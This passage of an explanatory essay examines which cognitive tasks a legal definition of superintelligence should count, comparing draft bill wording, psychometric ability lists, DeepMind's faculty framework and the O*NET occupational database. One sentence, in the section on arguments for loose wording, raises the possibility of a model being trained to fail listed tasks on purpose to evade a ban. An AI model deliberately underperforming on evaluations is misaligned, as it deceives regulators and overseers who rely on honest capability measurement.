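# Which cognitive tasks should a legal definition of superintelligence count?

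## Why a ban on superintelligence needs a set of tasks

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that surpasses human beings in thinking generally, rather than at one thing, such as chess. For most of the word's history, it was mostly philosophers and computer scientists who used it, to discuss a machine that nobody yet knew how to build. Since 2025, campaigners have asked governments to forbid its development, mainly because people might be unable to control it. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that by September 2026 there were bills to do this in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

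A law banning superintelligence has to specify which systems it forbids. Most drafters so far have defined a superintelligent system as one that does better than humans over some wide range of mental work, but they haven't specified how wide the range is or what belongs in it. Such a definition needs a *task set*, the collection of tasks over which it compares an AI with humans. Without one, the phrase "most tasks" has no definite meaning, because the total is unspecified.

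### The wordings on offer

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom did not specify whose interest counts, but this hardly matters for the book's purpose, which is to work out what would follow if such an intellect existed. The intellect Bostrom had in mind is so far ahead of people that it would qualify under any sensible list of domains.

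In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Bostrom's definition used a different comparison and counted domains rather than tasks. Medicine is one domain but contains thousands of tasks, and a system could be the better doctor overall while losing to humans at hundreds of them. A separate sentence in the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a different American bill, quotes the call for a prohibition but omits the phrase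 about cognitive tasks.

Some authors drop the "essentially". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans "at all cognitive tasks". Taken literally, that would exempt a system that did worse than people at a single trivial task. Presumably nobody intends this, but signatories would need another reading to apply, and this wording doesn't include one.

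### The drafting of S. 5493

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, in a press release from Sanders' office titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and its Senate number is S. 5493. Its definition of superintelligence has two parts, one about cognitive performance and one about the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Only the cognitive part depends on a general range of tasks.

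Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out the cognitive part of the definition. It covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that could reach that level with an easy modification. Senators had used similar language a year earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, introduced on 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* paraphrases that bill's test for superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognition across most domains. The bill's opening findings, in the copy at congress.wiki, refer to capabilities "in virtually all domains", so the bill uses two different ranges.

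The similarity suggests borrowing, which would be normal. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook that draws on interviews with legislative staff, reports that drafters often reuse earlier definitions of AI whole or with light changes, even when the new law has a quite different aim. The aims of these two bills differ in this way, since S. 2938 set up a testing and evaluation programme and S. 5493 would impose prison sentences.

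Press accounts of the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September differ from the summary. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks". These are journalists' paraphrases of the clause, not quotations. In all three, a system must exceed humans, whereas the summary also counted one that could "match" them. The accounts differ on the range of tasks. The Associated Press story gives no range, Roll Call doesn't specify how many domains, and Stan has "most" where the summary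 had "a broad range".

The loss of "match" narrows the ban considerably. Roll Call explains the customary distinction: artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would equal human reasoning, and superintelligence would surpass it. The summary's wording would have outlawed a system that matched people across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would have covered AGI as well, and possibly a model that already existed. On the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The sponsors' wording also varied. A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and does not mention matching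 it.

If Stan's "most" reflects the bill's own wording, it also affects the ban's scope. A range of tasks can be broad and still cover well under half of what people do with their minds, while "most" means more than half of a set that can be counted. A drafter who replaces a broad range with "most" therefore makes the ban narrower and more dependent on a list of tasks that nobody has written yet.

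### Four missing choices

Neither Bostrom's definition nor the Statement includes a list of domains or tasks, a rule for how much each counts, or a method of adding up the results. The sponsors' summary of S. 5493 has none of these, and no press account of the introduced bill mentions any. Somebody has to make four choices to turn phrases like these into a test.

- The **task set** fixes what goes on the list at all. Proving theorems is surely a cognitive task. Whether comforting a grieving friend is one, or parking a lorry, is less obvious.
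- The **weights** fix how much each task or group of tasks counts towards the total. They add up to 1. A drafter who never mentions weights has still chosen some, since counting every task once gives the most influence to whichever kind of work the list splits into the most entries.
- The **combining rule** turns many results into one score. An arithmetic mean lets great strength in one place make up for weakness in another. A rule that takes the lowest result does not.
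- The **pass mark** is the score at which a system legally counts as superintelligent. "Most", "virtually all" and "essentially all" are pass marks in words.

The simplest way to put the four together is a weighted average, which gives the system's *coverage* of the task set:

coverage = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task group i, and sᵢ is the share of tasks in that group on which the AI meets the required comparison with humans. The comparison is a separate matter that the formula takes as given. It might be "equals the average adult" or, as in the Statement, "significantly outperforms all humans", and a stricter comparison lowers every sᵢ. Take an imaginary system and a task set with three groups:

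| Task group | Weight (w) | Share of tasks met (s) | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and analytical work | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Dealing with people | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Long projects with shifting goals | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The coverage is 0.48 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.72. If the pass mark is "most", meaning anything above 0.5, this system counts as superintelligent and its maker may be a criminal. If the pass mark is "essentially all", and a court takes that to mean 0.95, the same system is legal by a wide margin. If the combining rule instead takes the lowest group result, the score is 0.30, and the system doesn't count as superintelligent even under "most" until its worst group result rises above 0.5.

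The choice of tasks matters because present AI systems have an *uneven profile*, meaning that they are far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. If a system were better than people at everything, or worse at everything, the result would be the same whichever tasks a test included. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it limited the estimate to "well-specified tasks". That limit is a choice of task set. A statute that refers to "domains or tasks" in general gives a court no such limit to apply.

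### Why the gap matters more in a criminal law

The Institute for Law & AI's review *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems, distinguishes definitions that help researchers build the technology, definitions that help them study its effects, and definitions that help governments regulate it. Researchers can work with a vague definition. If two of them disagree about whether a borderline system is superintelligent, their papers may cause confusion, but either can adopt a more precise term later. A statutory definition determines whom the law binds and what an agency has authority to enforce, and the people bound by it cannot simply adopt a different one.

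According to its summary, S. 5493 punishes crossing that boundary with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. An opinion piece in Reason that opposes the bill says the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk of the forbidden result. The forbidden result here is a system that exceeds humans across the relevant range of tasks, and a developer cannot estimate the risk of building one without knowing roughly which tasks count. Two honest engineers with the same test results could put a model's coverage at 0.4 and at 0.8 because they used different lists of tasks. Courts would treat this as a problem of fair notice, the principle that a criminal statute must let people know in advance what it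 forbids.

The estimate is even harder because the ban applies to development, so the developer has to make it before there is a system to test. The summary also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A cautious company would therefore have to predict how an unfinished model would perform, after untried modifications, on a set of tasks that nobody has specified.

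If the legislature does not specify which tasks count, courts or agencies will have to decide. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that courts in many jurisdictions read statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, which can differ from the meaning experts intend. A judge's or jury's sense of what counts as a cognitive task would then determine the task set, which could vary from one trial to the next. An agency might choose the tasks better, but Adams and colleagues warn legislators not to rely on that. They argue that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, obliges Congress to get definitions right in the text itself. That is somewhat too strong, since Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The summary of S. 5493 describes a new agency with "clear rules and model review processes",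 but it does not mention any instruction for that agency to draw up a list of tasks.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the wording loose. If the list of tasks is published, developers could train a model to fail a few of them on purpose, and no legislator in 2026 can foresee which tasks will matter in 2030. Precise thresholds can also go out of date quickly. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed number of operations per second, and according to the review, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. The review calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a term in the law stands in for what legislators care about but later stops matching it.

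The export threshold was at least a number, so everyone could see when it had gone out of date. The meaning of a phrase like "a broad range of domains or tasks" depends on who applies it, so it can drift without anyone noticing. Other open standards in law are of limited help as comparisons. Jurors asked about "reasonable care" can picture a careful driver, but it is much less clear what they would picture when asked about most cognitive tasks. A prosecutor might avoid the difficulty by relying on the disempowerment part of the definition or on the bill's separate list of "precursor" traits, but then the cognitive part would serve no purpose and the drafters could leave it out.

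There are five main positions on which tasks a legal definition of superintelligence should count. The first is to count human mental abilities, using a classification such as Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from statistical analysis of how people's test scores vary together. The second is to count the tasks people do in their jobs, as recorded in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The third is to weight work by its economic value, so that a task counts for more if people pay more for it. The fourth, proposed by theorists of machine intelligence, is to count all possible tasks, including ones no human has ever attempted. The fifth is to use no general task set and identify the forbidden systems in some other way, for instance by their specific dangerous capabilities.

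## Counting human mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century identifying human mental abilities, and a legislature could adopt one of their lists. The statute would name abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual perception instead of referring to "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system would count as superintelligent once it outperformed people on enough of the listed abilities.

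There is a strong case for counting human mental abilities. The list is short enough to print in a schedule at the back of an act. Publishers already sell tests for many of the abilities, along with norms, which are tables showing how large samples of people performed. The list also describes minds rather than the current job market. If an occupation disappeared next year, a list of jobs and any weights based on wages would have to change, but working memory would still be the same ability. That stability matters a lot in a definition that may stay in force for decades.

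Courts also have experience with such tests. The US Constitution bars the execution of people with an intellectual disability, and judges deciding who is exempt hear evidence about IQ scores. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a strict cut-off at an IQ of 70 because it did not account for the tests' margin of error. Criminal law can evidently use psychometric evidence, as long as courts don't treat a score as exact.

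### From test scores to abilities

Psychologists derive many of these lists, including the one in CHC theory, by a statistical method called factor analysis. Suppose a thousand people take thirty short tests. Those who do well on a vocabulary test usually do well on a reading test, but their vocabulary is a poorer guide to how quickly they can cross out every letter "e" on a page. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce the observed pattern. With one factor, the model for a person's score is:

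score on test i = τᵢ + λᵢF + error

F is the person's level on the factor, with 0 as the average. The loading λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on the factor, and the intercept τᵢ is the score that a person of average level should get. If the test scores and the factor are standardised, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. The researcher looks for the loadings whose predicted correlations come closest to the observed ones, and adds more factors if one doesn't fit well enough. Naming the factors is a matter of judgement. If the tests with high loadings all involve picturing shapes, the researcher will probably call the factor visual processing.

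The factors usually correlate with one another, so researchers can run the analysis again on the factors themselves, which produces a hierarchy such as CHC theory. This theory combines the work of Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell and Horn separated the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from accumulated knowledge, and later added other broad abilities. Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test data in a 1993 book. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom, 16 broad abilities above them, and a single general ability, known as *g*, at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term memory, and reading and writing, but also smell, touch and bodily movement.

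### Ten domains at 10% each

The most developed attempt to apply CHC theory to machines defines AGI, not superintelligence. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, who include McGrew among the paper's 33 authors, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose CHC because they regard it as the best-validated model of human intelligence, and they note that almost all the major tests that clinicians give to one person at a time moved towards it in the late 1990s and 2000s.

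"A Definition of AGI" turns the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. It leaves out touch and motor skills because the aim is to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, usually worth 1% to 4% each. Each narrow ability has example questions, and many have a pass mark on an existing test.

General knowledge, for instance, includes 2% for common sense. To earn it, a system must score more than 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and more than 80% on a set about everyday morality, without searching the web. Another 2% is for science, which requires the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, taken by American high school pupils. One subject out of physics, chemistry and biology earns 1%, and two earn the full 2%, so a system that knew no biology could still get full marks for science.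 In arithmetic, a score of more than 95% on a set of school word problems is enough if the system hasn't memorized the answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues define a collection of tasks, so that a tester can use the best tests available at the time rather than depend on particular datasets, which go out of date. They say they usually treat a pass on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, although several entries in their appendices call it sufficient, subject to checks. They also accept that different graders may reach different totals, and they leave readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable. This is workable for researchers, but in a prosecution the defence could hire its own grader, who might reach a different total.

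The "well-educated adult" is demanding. A score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered every one of the tested areas, and a college degree alone doesn't imply that. Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass marks themselves instead of taking them from a sample of adults who had sat the whole battery. They applied it to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
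|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Invented facts, some fluency tests |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Mostly visual reasoning and perception |
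| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Every weight here is 0.1, so GPT-5's coverage is 0.57. Hendrycks and colleagues require a coverage of 1.0 for AGI. GPT-5 would already qualify under a statute that required only that a system match a well-educated adult on most of the list.

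They weight the ten scores equally to give priority to breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. A ban can't fully follow this advice, because it must either apply to a system or not.

The tests are also limited in scope. The examples are in English, and some are specific to American culture. The knowledge tests cover only a selection of subjects. The authors leave out specialized skills that employers pay for, and they say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They offer no test battery for superintelligence. In a list of related terms, they repeat Bostrom's definition, including "virtually all domains of interest", but they don't say that their own ten domains are the ones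 of interest.

Published scores for newer models are hard to find. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also takes its scores from their table. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to gain most of the missing points and thought only memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

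The 57% is certainly out of date for the best systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. GPT-5 had lost three points on related reasoning tests. But according to the same comparison, nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions, so a third column of the table cannot be filled in.

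### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also divides human cognition into ten parts, but mostly different ones. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses, switching between ideas). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

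Burnell and colleagues chose these ten abilities because research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, suggests they are important for intelligent behaviour. They didn't derive the list from factor analysis of test scores. They call it a starting point and hypothesize that these ten are the key capabilities.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
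|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Own domain | No separate faculty |
| World knowledge | Own domain | Part of memory |
| Speed | Own domain | Measured separately |
| Attention | No separate domain | Own faculty |
| Metacognition | No separate domain | Own faculty |
| Planning | 1% of the total, under reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Understanding other people | Spread across several domains | Own faculty |
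| Motor control | Left out | Part of generation |
| Human standard | Well-educated adult | Representative sample of adults |
| Result | Total and profile | Profile |

The differences are large enough to affect a verdict. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, and GPT-5 earned 29 of those 30 points. None of the three is a faculty on the DeepMind list. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed, which Burnell and colleagues don't treat as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give 3% of the score for producing images and short videos, while Burnell and colleagues mention native image generation as something that AI systems can do and humans can't. A well-educated adult might therefore score below the level that *A Definition of AGI* sets for a well-educated adult.

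Burnell and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They propose giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The questions would be private, so that no system could have trained on them, and an independent party would audit the results. For each faculty, the evaluators would work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. This is much closer to something a court could use, since "better than 50% of adults in all ten faculties" is a factual claim with a margin of error.

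The tests are further behind. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest evaluation gap, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. A legislature that adopted the list that month would have lacked good tests for half the abilities on it.

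A drafter would also have to decide how much help the system may have. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability, as when a model that can't store new memories keeps everything in a very long prompt. Their test battery is meant to expose such gaps. Burnell and colleagues would rather test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that a search engine can turn a test of memory into a test of searching. The choice can change scores considerably. In AGI Society's figures, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next.

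Testing the whole system seems right for a ban. If people want to forbid superintelligence because it might escape control, it hardly matters whether the system stores its plans internally or in a file. But such a test does not measure mental abilities in the psychologists' sense, since psychologists usually restrict outside tools to isolate the ability being tested.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in machines

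Factors summarize how people differ. If everyone had an ability equally, scores on it would not vary, so factor analysis could not find it, however much daily life depended on it. Almost any healthy adult remembers today's important conversations tomorrow, so a test of that would do little to distinguish one adult from another, but it distinguished GPT-5 from people very well. AI systems may also differ from each other in different ways than people do. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor captured 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks.

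Comparing a person with a machine on one test therefore requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both groups. According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), researchers check for it by fitting the factor model to both groups and seeing whether the parameters agree. Strong invariance requires both the loadings and the intercepts to match, while a weaker form requires only matching loadings.

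The weaker form isn't enough for a legal comparison. An imaginary picture puzzle might have a loading of 10 in both groups but an intercept of 50 for people and 30 for AI systems, because the systems misread the pictures. A system that reasons one unit better than the average person would then score 30 + 10 = 40, below the average person's 50. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown that the intercepts, or their equivalent for multiple-choice answers, match as well.

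Something like this seems to have happened with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Their low scores on the image version mostly reflected difficulty processing the images, rather than the weak reasoning a psychologist would normally infer.

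Most direct studies of invariance in AI systems have used questionnaires about personality or attitudes. *GYROval* (2026) reports one by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 instruments to 56 models. These questionnaires often pair opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Correlations between opposite sets of items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in the human samples, but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models, because the models tended to give similar answers to both. This kind of response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

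Other papers report similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality inventory on which language models' answers could look internally consistent even though the five-factor structure the test relies on was absent. This is worrying because internal consistency is a common check on a test's quality. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the dimensions on which people differ may not transfer cleanly to language models.

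These findings are only indirect evidence against ability tests. A model can agree with every statement on a personality questionnaire because there are no right answers, but it can't solve 95% of a set of word problems that way. The studies do show that a drafter can't assume invariance, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question for CHC-based tests of AI.

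Defenders of an ability list can reasonably reply that a ban concerns what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues deliberately look only at what a system accomplishes, such as solving a puzzle, and ignore how it does so.

Under this reply, however, the test items have to stand for thousands of untested tasks. A person's top mark in a physics exam is good evidence that they can solve other physics problems, because long experience shows that people who can do the first can usually do the second. Without similar evidence about AI systems, a pass shows little more than that the system can answer those particular items. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions and trying similar ones, which catches memorized answers but doesn't show that the system can do the other tasks in the domain.

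Another reply is that strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* notes that researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether they need it, and that a widely used index of human values fails the test across countries. If human groups also fail the test, failure can't by itself make a comparison worthless. But a criminal trial may require more accuracy than a survey of national values.

### Disputes about CHC theory

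Psychologists also disagree about how well CHC theory describes people. It is named partly after Carroll, who believed in a general ability, and Horn, who rejected the idea. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2019 discussions of the theory's strengths and limits, by Wasserman and by Canivez and Youngstrom. Critics have long argued that general ability explains most of the reliable variation in intelligence-test scores, which leaves little for each broad ability to explain. Researchers who re-analyse commercial tests have also often found fewer factors than the publishers say the tests measure.

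When broad abilities are weighted equally, their number determines how much each one counts, so these disputes can change a score. McGrew's list of 16 has one ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while *A Definition of AGI* has a separate domain for each. Merging those two domains and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 61%.

A legislature could choose a list of abilities without knowing the true structure of the mind. Law often settles by convention what science leaves open, as with the voting age, and hardly anyone doubts that reasoning and memory belong on the list. This is a fair defence of using some list, but a legislature that relies on it can no longer claim that the century of testing determines which list to use or how to weight it.

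### Measuring above the human range

A scale that ends at a well-educated adult can't measure how far a system is above one. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Neither system could score above 10% for mathematics on this scale.

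How much it matters that a scale stops at the human level depends on the wording of the ban. The sponsors' summary of S. 5493 covered systems that "match or exceed" humans, and such a scale can show a match. The Statement on Superintelligence requires that a system "significantly outperforms all humans", which the scale can't show.

The DeepMind method also covers higher levels of performance. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, and a stronger test in which the system equals or beats the best person in the sample. They caution that any practical sample will miss part of the human range, and that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. For example, a random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.1% chance of including anyone from the top millionth of the population. Evaluators could partly address this by recruiting leading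 specialists for each ability, but the sample would no longer be representative.

A drafter could also define superintelligence by distance. Todd reports a definition from AI Futures, a forecasting group, under which a superintelligence must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, on virtually every cognitive task. If a is the AI's score, b the best human's and m the median professional's, the condition is:

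a − b ≥ 2(b − m)

With a median of 50 and a best human score of 80, the system would need 140. No test marked out of 100 can produce that, so the definition needs a scale without a top. Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest for calculating scores, can supply one. In its simplest form, a system with ability θ solves an item of difficulty d with this probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

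Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, which has no upper limit. But to place a system well above every human, evaluators need items that hardly any human can solve. They would have to estimate the difficulty of those items mainly from the results of AI systems. This raises the invariance problem again, because the items may no longer measure the human ability.

Reading speed is measured in words per minute and memory span in items, so "ten times the best human" has a clear meaning for both. Other abilities have a natural maximum. *A Definition of AGI* includes a reading question about how long the warranty on a bicycle battery lasts. Most adults can answer it correctly, so no system can do far better than they do. A ban that applied only to systems far above humans in every domain would never apply unless it had a separate rule for domains like this.

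## Counting the tasks people do at work

To most people, a "cognitive task" is something like drafting a contract or diagnosing an illness, not an exercise in fluid reasoning. Governments already keep lists of such tasks to describe jobs. A statute could adopt one of these lists, most obviously the American O*NET, as its task set.

The list has practical advantages. It is official and free to download, and the Labor Department will go on sponsoring it whether or not anyone bans superintelligence. Its entries are concrete enough for a juror to picture, and American decisions about disability benefits are already based on an official list of occupations. An occupational list also avoids much of the trouble over measurement invariance, because evaluators compare two pieces of work. A lawyer can judge whether an AI's contract is better than a colleague's without knowing whether the two have the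 same mental abilities.

### How the database is built

Version 31.0 of O*NET, from August 2026, lists 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. Each statement belongs to one occupation. For example, one statement for gambling cage workers, who handle the money in casinos, is "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons". Analysts link most statements to 2,087 broader descriptions called detailed work activities, which can apply to many occupations. These fall under 332 intermediate activities, which belong to a few dozen general ones.

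O*NET's *Task Ratings* cover 911 occupations on three scales. Importance is an average score from 1 to 5. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Frequency shows how many of them do the task at each of seven rates, such as hourly, daily or yearly. A drafter could turn these ratings into weights, so that a task people do every hour counts for more than one they do once a year.

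To collect the ratings, O*NET staff sample employers and then sample workers within each one. If workers are hard to find, staff recruit experts instead. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year and have five years' experience of doing, teaching or supervising it. An occupation needs at least 15 valid responses to each of three questionnaires. The questions about tasks appear on all three, so when the survey goes through employers, at least 45 people rate the tasks. That is a small sample for an occupation with a million members, though probably large enough to tell a central task from a marginal one. Response rates have been falling, so the programme now relies more on experts.

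According to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, each release from 2003 to 2025 refreshed between 54 and 126 occupations with data from workers or experts. At 100 a year, the usual number from 2017 to 2021, covering all of the about 900 occupations takes nine years. Legislators are among the few occupations that the programme doesn't plan to survey, so it will have no ratings from them of their own work, such as drafting laws.

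The pace has picked up since then. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that workers and experts supplied new data for 208 occupations in August 2026. At 208 occupations a year, a full round would take between four and five years.

### Picking out the cognitive tasks

The database includes many physical tasks, such as lifting, driving and cutting, so a definition limited to cognitive tasks needs a filter. To build one, the drafter decides whether to sort the task statements or the broader activities, chooses a test for what counts as cognitive, applies it to every entry, and rescales the weights of the remaining tasks so that they add up to 1 again.

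The choice of filter matters a great deal, even for four of the sample statements in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three possible filters are an activity filter, which keeps a task if the broader activity it falls under is mainly about information or money; a computer filter, which keeps a task if somebody could do all of it at a computer; and a judgement filter, which keeps a task if a substantial part of it calls for judgement.

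| Task statement | Activity filter | Computer filter | Judgement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage workers: "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" | In | Out | In |
| Online merchants: "Deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment" | In | In | Out |
| Computer systems engineers: "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" | In | In | In |
| Acute care nurses: "Set up, operate, or monitor invasive equipment and devices" | Out | Out | In |

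Another reader might dispute some of these verdicts. Suppose an AI system does better than people at the e-mails and the system monitoring, and worse at the other two tasks. With equal weights, its coverage is 0.67 under the activity filter, 1.0 under the computer filter and 0.33 under the judgement filter. If the law banned systems that outperform people at most of the counted tasks, this one would be illegal under the activity and computer filters but not under the judgement filter.

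Eloundou and colleagues argue against sorting tasks by activity, using the cage workers and the online merchants as examples. Both groups do tasks that come under "Execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cage workers' task involves standing at a counter with a customer, while the online merchants' task needs only a computer.

Sorting nearly 19,000 statements by hand is slow, so researchers often have language models do it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) compares two such sortings. In one, GPT-5 labelled tasks as physical or non-physical, using a method that its developers checked against human annotators. In the other, from 2023, GPT-4 judged whether language software could halve the time a task takes. GPT-4 judged that about 21% of the tasks in the physical group had at least some potential for this speed-up. Those tasks would count if a legal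 definition included whatever language software can speed up, but not if it excluded physical work.

The size of the subset also depends on how much additional software the drafter assumes will be built on the model. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks, and that additional software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. In the version of the database they used, those shares amount to roughly 2,900 statements and 9,100 to 10,800 statements. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used a lower threshold, keeping any task for which GPT-4 predicted a time saving of at least 10%, and so included many tasks that are only partly about text.

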